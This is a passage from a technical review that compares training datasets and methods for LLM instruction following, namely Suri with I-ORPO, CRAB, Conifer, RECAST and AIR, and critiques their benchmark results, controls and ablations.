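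*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), by contrast, suggests that prompts may not need to read like real requests to be useful for training. It rewrote the prompts of LIMA, a small, carefully chosen instruction dataset, as strings that look like nonsense to people but still carry meaning for a language model. Models trained on the rewritten prompts won 48.8% of comparisons with models trained on the originals, as judged by GPT-4o. Models trained with random or empty prompts did much worse.

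These results are compatible if odd content does more harm than odd wording. The rewritten LIMA prompts kept the original requests, while the requests in Magpie's prompts may differ from what users want. Back-translated prompts are mostly well worded but unnatural in their choice, number and combination of constraints. The result of Ma and colleagues is therefore more relevant, although they tested whole prompts and not added constraints.

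A narrow choice of constraints seems to matter. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* found that most models had overfitted to a small set of rule-checked constraints and struggled with new ones. Back-translation with a teacher model offers more variety than a fixed list of rules, but a teacher that proposes the same few types of constraint for nearly every response could cause a similar problem.

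The benchmark results for UltraIF are mixed. When An and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 UltraIF examples, it satisfied all the constraints in 54.0% of IFEval's prompts under strict scoring, compared with 46.4% after training on 13,000 Conifer examples and 47.1% after training on 10,000 AutoIF examples. However, AutoIF had a slightly higher soft satisfaction rate than UltraIF on FollowBench (60.4% against 59.5%), and Conifer scored higher than UltraIF on the instruction-following part of the LiveBench benchmark (45.6 against 42.2). Training on 10,000 ordinary ShareGPT prompts gave only 44.0% on IFEval, so realistic prompts alone weren't enough.

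UltraIF's filter may explain much of its advantage, since removing it lowered scores by 3.4 to 5.4 points. Isolating the effect of naturalness would require training two models on the same seed responses, with the same number of equally accurate constraints per prompt. One model's constraints would follow the types and combinations that users choose, and the other's would follow those the teacher model tends to generate. Testing both models on real requests, such as those in WildIFEval, would show how much the difference matters to users.

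## Training experiments that keep the original response

Suri and CRAB are the main tests of what a model learns when the original response stays in the training data. Both date from 2024 and used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which were small even then, so their scores are outdated. Their comparisons between training methods are still useful because they help show whether constraints derived from an existing text teach a model to follow constraints when writing a new one.

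### Suri: one text, two prompts

Pham and colleagues used 10,000 of Suri's texts for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. They trained two models from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which could already follow simple instructions. Suri-SFT learned to write each text from its true prompt by supervised fine-tuning, while Suri-I-ORPO also learned from the false prompts.

I-ORPO (instructional odds ratio preference optimisation) is a variant of ORPO, an algorithm that adds a preference term to the fine-tuning loss. ORPO compares a better and a worse response to the same prompt, while I-ORPO compares the same response under a true and a false prompt. Let c⁺ be the true constraints and c⁻ the false ones. The loss for one example is

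L = −log P(y | x, c⁺) + λ × [−log σ(log r)],

where r = odds(y | x, c⁺) / odds(y | x, c⁻), odds = P / (1 − P) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Pham and colleagues set λ to 0.4. As in ORPO, P is an average probability per token, because the probability of a whole text of several thousand tokens is practically zero.

Since σ(log r) = r / (1 + r), the added term equals log(1 + 1/r). Suppose the model gives the text a P of 0.20 under both prompts. Then r is 1 and the term is 0.69. If training raises P to 0.25 under the true prompt and lowers it to 0.10 under the false one, the odds are 1/3 and 1/9, r is 3, and the term falls to 0.29. (Real differences are much smaller, since one constraint affects few of the words in a long text.)

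Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first part of the loss, which falls whenever the text becomes more probable, even if it becomes equally probable under the false prompt. A model can therefore reach a fairly low loss while ignoring constraints that carry little information. I-ORPO adds the second part, which stays at 0.69 if the model ignores the constraint.

Each I-ORPO prompt had only one constraint, so that the model could learn which difference mattered. Pham and colleagues trained both models with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, because they saw no sign of learning when they updated the whole model with I-ORPO. They stopped after two passes over the data. More passes made the texts longer but also more repetitive.

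### Recognising a false constraint and obeying a true one

To test whether the models could tell true constraints from false ones, Pham and colleagues measured how often each model gave the original text a higher probability under the true prompt than under the false one. Guessing would score 50%. The table includes a control model that received ordinary fine-tuning on single-constraint prompts, as in I-ORPO.

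| Constraints shown | How many are false | Starting model | Suri-SFT | One-constraint SFT | Suri-I-ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 90.6% | 99.8% | 99% | 100% |
| All | Half | 92.1% | 99.2% | 94% | 100% |
| All | One | 90.4% | 91.0% | 65% | 98.3% |
| Half | All shown | 79.7% | 97.8% | 96% | 99.9% |
| One | One | 62.5% | 81.2% | 76% | 98.4% |

I-ORPO improved on the starting model by 8 to 36 points. The paper describes the gain as at least 10% in every setting, which its figures don't quite support. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is largest when only one constraint is false. The control shows that the advantage comes from the added loss term, since one-constraint prompts alone made the model worse than Suri-SFT in every row.

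However, the test closely resembles the training. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false constraints for both with the same prompt, and its edits may have a recognisable style. If false constraints more often begin with "do not", for example, a model could learn to lower the probability of any text that follows such wording. Pham and colleagues list the effect of surface features as an open question. One way to check would be to include stories for which "do not include cliffhangers" is the true constraint.

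The models also did not show this ability in a more direct test. Pham and colleagues showed them a text with both prompts and asked which prompt had produced it. Every model, including the two trained on Suri, always chose the prompt that came first.

What matters more is whether the models obey constraints when they write. Two annotators read texts that the trained models had written for 30 test prompts, with 321 constraints in total:

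| Compliance | Suri-SFT | Suri-I-ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 67% | 68% |
| Partial | 17% | 16% |
| None | 16% | 16% |

I-ORPO raised the detection of a single false constraint from 81% to 98%, but barely changed compliance with true constraints. With 321 constraints, the margin of error on each figure is at least ±5 points, and the annotators agreed little on individual constraints, so the evaluation could have missed a modest improvement in compliance.

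These figures also do not show that training on Suri improved compliance, because nobody rated the starting model's texts in the same way. The paper includes a few passages by all three models and says that each makes a decent attempt at its constraint. The test constraints also came from the same pipeline as the training constraints, which favours the trained models.

### What I-ORPO did improve

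The clearest effect of training on Suri is that the model writes longer texts. The test prompts asked for 5,000 tokens. The starting model wrote about 1,100 on average, Suri-SFT about 4,800 and Suri-I-ORPO about 5,100. Some phrase of five words or tokens appeared at least three times in 24% of Suri-I-ORPO's texts and 29% of Suri-SFT's, compared with 12% of the starting model's, which were much shorter.

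Every training text had at least 2,048 words, so the models may have learned to write at length whatever the prompt said, rather than to obey length requests. Asking for 500 tokens as well as 5,000 would have distinguished the two.

The annotators also compared texts from Suri-I-ORPO and Suri-SFT side by side. They preferred Suri-I-ORPO's texts for how informatively they covered a given constraint (73%), how coherently they fitted it in (72%) and how enjoyable they were to read (67%). They described Suri-SFT's texts as repetitive, with confusing plots and missing endings. Pham and colleagues attribute the missing endings to having cut the training texts short, although Suri-I-ORPO trained on the same texts and usually finished its stories.

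If these figures come from 30 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about ±16 points, so the preference on coherence is clearly above 50% and the preference on enjoyment is only just above it. Agreement between the annotators was again close to chance. That is possible even if both leaned towards Suri-I-ORPO, because two people who each choose it at random 72% of the time will agree in 60% of cases. The overall preference is therefore more credible than any single judgment.

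I-ORPO thus seems to have produced better long texts without a measurable gain in compliance, though the experiment doesn't isolate what made the texts better. Pham and colleagues tried it on only one model. Researchers have since applied preference training for complex instructions to larger models. For example, *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method works on models from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and that the largest surpasses GPT-4o.

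### CRAB against Conifer

CRAB allows a more direct comparison with forward generation. Qi and colleagues trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on a mixture of CRAB and ordinary ShareGPT conversations. They then gave each model preference training (DPO) on UltraFeedback, a general collection of better and worse responses that doesn't focus on constraints. Sun and colleagues had used the same two stages for Conifer, mixing about 13,000 Conifer conversations with 53,000 from ShareGPT.

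The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. The IFEval figures average its four scores, and the FollowBench figures are hard satisfaction rates averaged over the five levels. Because Sun and colleagues didn't specify which version of Mistral 7B they used, Qi and colleagues also reran Conifer on the version they used themselves. The ShareGPT results come from Sun and colleagues.

| Training data | IFEval, fine-tuned | FollowBench, fine-tuned | IFEval, after DPO | FollowBench, after DPO |
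|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAB and ShareGPT | 54.5% | 43.3% | 59.3% | 49.4% |
| Conifer and ShareGPT, published | 53.9% | 44.9% | 55.7% | 50.0% |
| Conifer and ShareGPT, rerun | 53.3% | 45.0% | 55.8% | 48.7% |
| ShareGPT only | 46.3% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 47.7% |

After fine-tuning, CRAB and Conifer are effectively tied. A prompt-level score near 50% on IFEval has a margin of error of about ±4 points, and the FollowBench averages are only slightly more precise. After preference training, CRAB has a more substantial lead of 3.6 points on IFEval, and the gap is almost the same against the rerun of Conifer. On FollowBench, CRAB is slightly behind Conifer's published result but ahead of the rerun.

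One table in the appendix overstates CRAB's lead over Conifer on FollowBench because it compares different metrics. CRAB's average of 58.3% after preference training is a soft satisfaction rate, which gives partial credit, while the 48.7% for the rerun of Conifer is a hard rate. CRAB's correct hard rate is 49.4%.

On FollowBench, CRAB's fine-tuned model did better than the published Conifer model on prompts with one constraint (63.9% compliance against 54.3%) but worse at fully complying with four (30.4% against 40.8%). This is surprising because CRAB's training prompts averaged seven constraints. Conifer's training conversations progress from easy versions of a request to harder ones, and when Sun and colleagues reversed that order, full compliance at the two hardest levels fell from 35.6% to 33.1%. Perhaps a model learns little about individual constraints when a prompt contains seven at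 once, many of them trivially satisfied.

On FollowBench, CRAB's model did much better than Conifer's in the mixed category, which Qi and colleagues consider closest to real use, but much worse on style. CRAB had plenty of style constraints, so the likely cause is the narrow range of styles in its seed responses. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that forward generation is better for style and suggest combining it with back-translation.

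CRAB's clearest win came on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions without added constraints, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. After preference training, CRAB's model beat Conifer's in 60.6% of direct comparisons (about ±3.4 points), adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. The difference was smaller against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with adjusted win rates of 18.1% for CRAB and 17.1% for Conifer. CRAB's model won only 13.3% before preference training, so preference training on UltraFeedback contributed a good deal to the final score.

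### Reverse training

Qi and colleagues also used CRAB in an unusual way. In what they call reverse training, the model receives the prompt and response and learns to predict the constraints, by minimising

L_r = −log P(c | x, y).

Reverse training gives the student model the teacher's job in constraint back-translation, which is to write constraints that fit an existing response. Qi and colleagues reasoned that a model has to understand constraints in order to write them. In the earlier formula, p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) × q(c | x, y), reverse training teaches the second factor, and training on ordinary conversations teaches the first. A model that has learned both factors has what it needs to follow constraints, though nothing in the training makes it combine them when it writes a response.

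Reverse training could help more directly if the model wrote several responses and kept the one from which it could best predict the requested constraints. But Qi and colleagues tested only ordinary generation.

The loss on CRAB was L = αL_f + (1 − α)L_r, where L_f is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and L_r is the reverse-training loss. According to the paper, α was 0 for 70% of the training and 1 for the rest. Read literally, this means the model practised writing responses to constrained prompts for only 30% of the training on CRAB and did reverse training for the rest. The paper uses α in the same way when it describes the ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), so this is probably not a misprint. Qi and colleagues also divided the dataset between the two kinds of training. If they divided it in the same proportions, the model learned to write responses from only about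 4,000 of the 13,500 examples.

The ablations used Mistral 7B without preference training:

| Version | IFEval | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.5% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| No ordinary training on CRAB | 53.9% | 42.1% | 48.0% |
| No reverse training | 52.1% | 42.6% | 47.3% |
| No demonstrations in the prompts | 53.6% | 40.3% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary and reverse training mixed throughout | 53.1% | 38.2% | 45.7% |
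| No constraints on syntax | 50.9% | 36.5% | 43.7% |
| Instruction back-translation | 52.7% | 39.7% | 46.2% |

Removing ordinary training on CRAB lowered the score by only 0.9 points. That model learned to answer prompts from ShareGPT and used CRAB only to predict constraints, so it was never trained to write CRAB's responses. Nearly all of the benefit, if there was one, remained without that training, although the usual argument for back-translation is that the model learns from responses that really do satisfy their constraints.

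The ablation doesn't quite measure the value of ordinary training, because removing it also allowed more reverse training. If the paper printed the weights the wrong way round, the result would be even stranger, since Qi and colleagues would have removed 70% of the original training on CRAB with almost no effect.

Other rows suggest that small differences here mean little. Mixing the two kinds of training, instead of keeping them separate, gave a lower score than leaving out either one, which Qi and colleagues suggest is due to overfitting. Removing constraints on syntax lowered the score by 5.2 points, nearly six times as much as removing all of the ordinary training on CRAB. These effects may be real, but they are hard to reconcile, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

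The same caution applies to CRAB's lead over instruction back-translation, 48.9% to 46.2%. Qi and colleagues plausibly conclude that inferring the task and constraints together gives worse data. But if the instruction back-translation model had no reverse training, it is fairer to compare it with CRAB's 47.3% without that training, which reduces the lead to about one point.

### The missing control

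The training mixes for CRAB and Conifer both included ShareGPT, which contains many real requests with constraints. To measure what CRAB adds, Qi and colleagues would have needed to train the same model on ShareGPT alone, with the same settings. Their appendix includes ShareGPT-only results, but these come from other papers.

For Mistral 7B, the control is borrowed from Sun and colleagues. CRAB scores 8.2 points higher than this control on IFEval but only 0.4 higher on FollowBench (2.1 using the soft rates in the appendix). Conifer beats the same control by 7.6 points on IFEval and 2.0 on FollowBench, and this comparison is fairer because Sun and colleagues trained both models. The CRAB experiments used a quarter of their learning rate and half their batch size, so part of CRAB's gain could come from these settings.

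The control for Llama 3 8B, taken from the AutoIF paper, is less convincing. It scored 30.3% on IFEval, against 46.9% for CRAB's model. But Llama 3 8B scored 31.4% before any fine-tuning, so training on ShareGPT apparently did not improve the control's ability to follow constraints. Mistral 7B followed instructions passably after training on the same conversations, which suggests a problem with the control's training.

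The missing control matters more because of the ablation without ordinary training, which scored 48.0%, 3.4 points above Mistral's borrowed ShareGPT result of 44.6%. Reverse training may account for the difference, or ShareGPT alone may do equally well under Qi and colleagues' settings, in which case CRAB as a whole would have contributed about one point. ShareGPT alone scored higher than CRAB in a later retest by Guo and colleagues, which gives the second explanation some support.

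In the CRAB experiments, a 7B model trained on a mixture containing back-translated constraints performed about as well as one trained on a mixture containing Conifer, although CRAB's constraints came from Llama3-70B-Instruct and Conifer relied on GPT-4 Turbo throughout. The experiments don't show that the back-translated examples caused the improvement over ShareGPT.

### Do constraints make responses worse?

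Qi and colleagues attribute their win over Conifer on AlpacaEval to better training responses, since GPT-4 wrote Conifer's responses under constraints. They tested whether constraints make the writing worse by comparing responses to 100 prompts with and without constraints.

For the IFEval half of the test, they removed the constraints from 50 prompts by hand. For FollowBench, they paired the plain version of a request with its five-constraint version, keeping only pairs in which an answer to the constrained prompt would also answer the plain one. GPT-4o then scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including fluency and coherence. It gave full marks less often to responses to the constrained prompts on all four. In the paper's example, the response to the constrained prompt lacks detail and contains unfilled placeholders such as "[database name]".

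The result could have two causes. Some constraints limit how good any response can be, however skilled the writer; text in all capitals, for example, is harder to read. A model may also write worse than the constraint requires, for example by leaving placeholders in its answer. Only the second problem comes from forward generation, but the test measures the combined effect of both.

Back-translation mostly avoids demanding constraints, since it can only use those that an unconstrained response happened to satisfy. It doesn't remove the difficulty of meeting them. If a user later asks for a text without commas, the trained model still has to write one.

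The experiments by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues on banned punctuation and formatting separate the two causes better, because a writer can give the same information without semicolons, colons or bullet points. Models lost less content when they answered freely and then revised the answer to obey the ban than when they wrote under it from the start. At least part of the loss is therefore avoidable, which supports Qi and colleagues' suspicion for constraints of this kind. The result also suggests that forward generation can be improved without back-translation, by having the teacher write its response first and then revise it to fit the constraints.

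A direct test would derive constraints from an unconstrained response, then have the same model answer the prompt again with those constraints added. If both responses met the constraints, a judge would compare them without knowing which was which. Any difference in quality would then come from writing with the constraints in the prompt, since both responses would satisfy the same ones. The difference would probably be smaller than in the test of 100 prompts, because constraints that a response meets by accident tend to be easy.

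Training one model on each set of responses would then show whether the difference carries over to the student model. The win over Conifer on AlpacaEval can't show this, because the two datasets also differ in tasks, response length, conversation format and the models that wrote the responses.

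## Training experiments that replace the original response

RECAST (Guo et al., ICLR 2026) comes close to this test of old responses against new ones. Guo and colleagues trained models on prompts with extracted constraints, once with the original responses and once with newly written ones. Compared with models trained without extracted constraints, those trained on the original responses did worse and those trained on the new responses did better.

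### How RECAST makes an example

The seed data, Tülu 3 Persona IF, already came from forward generation. According to *Tülu 3* (2024), GPT-4o received a short description of a person, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", and one of 33 sample instructions written by the researchers. It then wrote a new instruction with a constraint that a program can verify, and a response to it. The samples cover the 25 constraint types in IFEval, and the process produced 29,980 instruction-response pairs.

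RECAST adds further constraints in five steps:

1. Nine rule extractors examine the response for its length, format, language, keywords, first words, last words, use of all capitals, use of all lower case and lack of commas. If the response is valid JSON, for example, a template adds a request for JSON.
2. A model decides which of ten judged types fit the response: tone, emotion, style, factuality, helpfulness, examples, background information, role, topic and situation. It writes several constraints for each, and a filter removes those that the response does not satisfy.
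3. A model selects the constraints that suit the prompt. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Doubao-1.5-Pro) then each rewrite the prompt to include them.
4. The same four models rank the rewrites. A Borda count, which gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks it, picks the winner.
5. All four models respond to the winning prompt and choose the best response in the same way. It replaces the original response.

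Guo and colleagues put the cost at $175, or less than a cent per example, though their breakdown doesn't list writing the new responses separately.

The last step turns RECAST into forward generation with constraints taken from existing text. A new response can break constraints that the old one satisfied, and some are hard to satisfy on purpose. One prompt in the dataset requires the word "artist" 13 times, and another requires an abstract on bankruptcy law that ends with "world". The seed responses had these properties by accident, but a model has to count or plan ahead to reproduce them.

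In return, the new response can fit whatever the rewritten prompt asks for, even if the rewriting changed a constraint.

### Two groups of scores

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on RECAST and eight other datasets, using the same settings for each. The table shows the most relevant datasets. The IFEval figures are loose prompt-level accuracy, and the FollowBench figures are hard satisfaction rates.

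| Training data | Llama, IFEval | Llama, FollowBench | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri | 18.3% | 4.0% | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| CRAB | 42.1% | 41.9% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Conifer | 43.6% | 44.7% | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| ShareGPT | 46.4% | 45.4% | 47.1% | 49.1% |
| Tülu 3 Persona IF | 73.9% | 55.4% | 73.9% | 56.9% |
| RECAST | 76.3% | 57.1% | 73.4% | 59.6% |

Apart from Suri's, the IFEval scores are either in the forties or in the seventies. Both datasets that produced scores in the seventies contain the Persona IF instructions, whose constraints are of exactly the types that IFEval tests. On Llama, Persona IF leads CRAB by 32 points on IFEval but by only 14 on FollowBench, which overlaps less with Persona IF's constraints. On Qwen, the lead is 29 points on IFEval and 12 on FollowBench. More than half of the IFEval lead may therefore come from training on the same kinds of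 constraint that IFEval tests.

The results in *Tülu 3* also suggest this. Its eight-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on the same IFEval metric after fine-tuning on a mixture that drew on 939,344 prompts. Fine-tuning on the 30,000 Persona IF examples alone worked as well.

Forward generation still leads CRAB on FollowBench. But GPT-4o wrote the Persona IF responses, and it was a stronger teacher than the models that produced most of CRAB's data. Persona IF also has more than twice as many examples.

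RECAST adds little to Persona IF on these two benchmarks. Its Llama model passed 13 more of IFEval's 541 prompts, and its Qwen model passed three fewer. The gains on FollowBench were 1.7 and 2.7 points. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The gains were larger on RECAST-Test, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues made themselves. These are averages over its four levels of difficulty:

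| Share of prompts with full compliance on | Llama, Persona IF | Llama, RECAST | Qwen, Persona IF | Qwen, RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged constraints | 62.8% | 70.0% | 62.6% | 71.1% |
| Rule-checked constraints | 10.8% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| All constraints | 7.4% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 9.6% |

Most of the improvement is in judged constraints, which makes sense because Persona IF has few of them. When prompts had only five constraints, the Persona IF models satisfied all five slightly more often than the RECAST models (19.5% on both base models, against 18.5% and 14.5% for RECAST).

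RECAST-Test probably makes RECAST look better than it is, because the test's tasks come from the RECAST dataset. The paper describes training on about 30,000 examples, nearly the whole dataset, and does not mention removing the test tasks.

The ranking of other models on this test is also strange. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and RECAST's Llama model beat both. On IFEval, however, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.6% in the *Tülu 3* evaluation, above RECAST's 76.3%.

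Guo and colleagues also tested the models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. The average of these two scores was the one measure on which CRAB did best of the nine fine-tuning datasets. Its averages on the two base models were 36.4% and 40.3%, compared with 32.1% and 35.0% for RECAST. Training on responses written without constraints may preserve general ability better, but CRAB's seed data also covers more general tasks, which could explain the result. The GPQA scores were at most 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

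### What went wrong with Suri?

Suri's scores seem to reflect a technical failure in training more than the quality of its data. Guo and colleagues limited each training example to 4,096 tokens, including the prompt. At about 1.3 tokens per word, and with a prompt of around 400 tokens, any response longer than about 2,800 words would lose its ending, and Suri's responses run to about 5,000 words. Training on many truncated responses gives a model few examples of how to finish one.

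Truncation may not be the whole explanation, though. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also trained on Suri with a 4,096-token limit, and one of their models had the opposite problem. Its answers to AlpacaEval prompts averaged 29 characters, compared with 1,017 for the model they started from. Cutting off the ends of long texts should not teach a model to write so little, so they may also have formatted the data incorrectly.

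Two other results suggest that Suri's method is not the cause. When Liu and colleagues applied it to web pages, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the teacher, the FollowBench score rose from 3.2% to 43.0%. Qi and colleagues evaluated the I-ORPO model that Pham and colleagues had trained on Suri, and it averaged 54.7% on IFEval and 29.0% on FollowBench. However, that model had an advantage because it could already follow instructions before this training.

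### Old and new prompts, old and new responses

The most important experiment in RECAST separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of the responses. The scores are again from RECAST-Test, but each is now the average of the three types of rate in the previous table.

| Prompts | Responses | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| Original | New | 27.0% | 25.5% |
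| With extracted constraints | Original | 18.3% | 13.9% |
| With extracted constraints | New | 30.5% | 31.3% |

The third row is constraint back-translation, which adds the extracted constraints to the prompts and keeps the old responses. This lowered the score by about 9 points on Llama and 13 on Qwen. If the constraints were true and correctly stated, the model should have learned at least as much as it did from the original data.

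The new responses helped with the new prompts but not with the original ones, so better writing in the responses can't explain the difference.

Guo and colleagues report only the overall average for each version, but these averages show that training on the old responses made both models worse at following judged constraints. The Llama model's average of 18.3% means that its three rates add up to 55%, so it satisfied all the judged constraints in at most 55% of prompts, even if it never satisfied all the rule-checked ones. The Llama model trained on the original data reached 63%, and the full RECAST model 70%. For Qwen, the same calculation gives at most 42%, compared with 63% and 71%.

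#### False constraints

The version with the new responses did better than the one with the seed responses. False constraints are an obvious possible explanation, but the rule-checked ones are unlikely to be the main problem, because a validation function confirmed that the seed response satisfied each of them. The new responses probably break these rules much more often, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 satisfied all the rules in only about 15% of RECAST-Test's ten-constraint prompts.

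The judged constraints are a more plausible cause, since nobody knows how many false ones the filter kept. With 8.6 judged constraints per prompt, a 5% error rate would leave more than a third of the prompts with at least one false constraint. By contrast, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 satisfied all the judged constraints in more than 80% of ten-constraint prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

But most of the constraints would still be true, so a modest error rate seems unlikely to make the model perform so much worse than one trained without constraints.

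#### Damage in rewriting

Rewriting would better explain why the new prompts did harm with the old responses but helped with the new ones, because a new response can follow an altered constraint that the old one doesn't satisfy.

The dataset has errors of this kind. For one prompt about genetically modified cacao, the extracted constraint is that the reply should open with the word "One". The rewritten prompt begins "One, provide a summary", despite an instruction not to apply constraints to the prompt's own text. Another seed prompt is for an abstract of exactly 150 words, but an extracted constraint allows 100 to 200, so a rewrite has to reconcile the two or include both.

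Adding the constraints as a plain list, without rewriting, would show how much of the damage comes from the rewriting step. If the old responses then did as well as the original data, the damage would come from the rewriting rather than from back-translation itself.

#### Constraints that the response barely reflects

Another possible cause doesn't depend on errors. GPT-4o wrote the old responses to satisfy the original instructions, so many of the extracted constraints describe them only loosely or are trivially satisfied, and training on these pairs may do little to teach a model to attend to the constraints. The teacher writes each new response to follow the constraints deliberately, which makes the connection between constraint and response easier to learn. This explanation is speculative, but a weaker connection would hurt performance on judged constraints in particular, since a judge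 looks for clear signs of compliance.

#### The shared pipeline

Guo and colleagues made the prompts in RECAST-Test the same way they made the training prompts. That may exaggerate the success of the full method, but it can't easily explain why the models trained with the old responses did much worse than the models trained on the original data. The models trained with the old responses had seen the same kind of prompt in training, which should have given them an advantage. Results for all four versions on IFEval and FollowBench would show whether training with the old responses also hurts performance on other tests.

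The ablation also doesn't show that extracting constraints from responses is better than inventing them. Showing that would require the four models to respond to prompts with just as many constraints, written by a model that hadn't seen a response. AIR includes a comparison closer to this.

### AIR: constraints that a model has just missed

AIR also replaces the original text, but it selects constraints that a model fails to satisfy. Liu and colleagues took web pages from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. A teacher model inferred a prompt for each page, rewrote the page as a chatbot answer and removed irrelevant material. It also scored the prompts, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least four out of five.

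The student model then answers the prompt. The teacher compares this answer with the rewritten page and writes one constraint that the page satisfies but the answer doesn't. For a casual review of a waterproof camera, for example, the constraint may be to highlight the key features. The researchers add this constraint to the prompt, the student answers again, and the process continues for up to five rounds. Finally, the teacher merges the constraints into one prompt and writes a new response.

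This procedure screens out many trivially satisfied constraints, because the student failed to meet each one before seeing it. A single failure is only a rough test. An optional check keeps only the constraints that the student still fails to meet after seeing them.

Liu and colleagues compared several sources of constraints, with the teacher writing the final response in every case. They started from two versions of Llama-3-8B, one already fine-tuned on a general chat dataset called UltraChat and the other on data from Tülu. The figures are hard satisfaction rates on FollowBench:

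| Source of the constraints | UltraChat version | Tülu version |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Teacher writes them directly | 47.2% | 47.6% |
| Comparison with the teacher's own answer | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| Comparison with the rewritten page | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| The same, with the optional check | 50.7% | 51.4% |

The second row is the closest to a matched forward baseline. Comparing the student's answers with an existing page scored 5.2 and 6.6 points higher than that baseline. However, most of the first gain and nearly half of the second also appeared when the teacher's own answer was the reference. The human-written source added only 1.1 and 3.5 points, which could be chance. Choosing constraints that the student misses therefore seems at least as important as taking them from a human text.

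A few constraints were enough to reach the best FollowBench score. With the Tülu version, the score rose from 49.8% after one round to 53.8% after two and 54.5% after three, then stopped improving. FollowBench has at most five constraints per prompt, so training with more, such as RECAST's 13.4 constraints, could still help on prompts with longer lists.

AIR also gives the clearest evidence on whether to keep a web page as the response. Models trained on simple inferred prompts, with no added constraints, scored about 21% on FollowBench when the responses were raw pages and about 45% when a model had rewritten the pages first. Before this training, Llama scored 41.0% and Qwen 47.7%, so training on raw pages lowered the scores sharply, while training on rewritten pages changed them only slightly.

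Natural text on the output side was an advantage in machine translation, but a web page is a poor example of a chatbot answer, even if a model infers a suitable prompt for it.

The quality of the page matters much less when it serves only as a source of constraints. Liu and colleagues trained one model on prompts from the 1,000 lowest-rated pages in their dataset, which scored 44.0% on FollowBench, and another on prompts from 1,000 random pages, which scored 45.9%. The teacher's size also made little difference. With Qwen teachers of 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the student scored 57.7%, 60.1% and 59.1%.

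Three annotators preferred AIR's prompts to CRAB's in 67% of comparisons and preferred CRAB's in 21%. But they also preferred AIR's prompts to real prompts from ShareGPT, 60% to 29%, so this preference doesn't measure how closely a prompt resembles a real request.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Qi and colleagues concluded that CRAB improves complex instruction following, while both retests found that it did no better than ordinary ShareGPT conversations on FollowBench. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because CRAB's own scores fell little or not at all. On IFEval, Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had a loose prompt-level accuracy of 43.8%, and Guo and colleagues got 42.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. On FollowBench, Guo and colleagues' CRAB model scored 41.9%, compared with 36.5% for the original.

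The difference between the two comparisons is in the control. Guo and colleagues' ShareGPT model scored 46.4% on IFEval, far above the borrowed average of 30.3% in the original comparison, even though the metric they used usually gives lower scores. The large improvement over ShareGPT on Llama 3 was therefore probably due to a weak control.

The results against Conifer are also fairly consistent. This table shows CRAB's score minus Conifer's after fine-tuning, in percentage points:

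| Experiment | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Mistral 7B, Conifer rerun | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | −0.2 | −7.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | – | −7.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | – | −10.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, same teacher and texts | – | −4.7 |

CRAB and Conifer score about the same on IFEval, and Conifer scores higher on FollowBench every time. Neither retest included the preference training that had given CRAB its clear lead on IFEval.

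Several differences could explain why CRAB fell further behind in the retests.

The first difference is the data mixture. Qi and colleagues combined CRAB with ShareGPT, whereas Guo and colleagues seem to have trained on each dataset alone, and Liu and colleagues used 10,000 examples from each. A model trained only on CRAB gets almost no examples without long lists of constraints, many of them trivially satisfied. The retests also appear to have left out reverse training, which had helped slightly in the original experiments.

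The base model also matters. In the AIR experiments, CRAB lowered the Llama model's FollowBench score by 1.1 points and the stronger Qwen model's by 6.2. CRAB's responses come from datasets released in 2023, and a model that already writes better answers may get worse by imitating them, even if the constraints are accurate. Methods that replace the response with one from a newer teacher avoid this problem.

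For the last row of the table, Liu and colleagues tried to remove differences in seed data and teachers by rebuilding every dataset from Dolma pages with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Conifer's lead over CRAB shrank from 7.1 points to 4.7, which suggests that Conifer's stronger original teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, accounted for part of the gap.

This comparison is hard to interpret, however, because CRAB's method needs existing pairs of prompts and responses, and Dolma has only web pages. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers got the pairs. If they used the pages as responses, CRAB had the same handicap as the models trained on raw pages. They also list a rebuilt version of ShareGPT, although nobody can regenerate real conversations from web pages.

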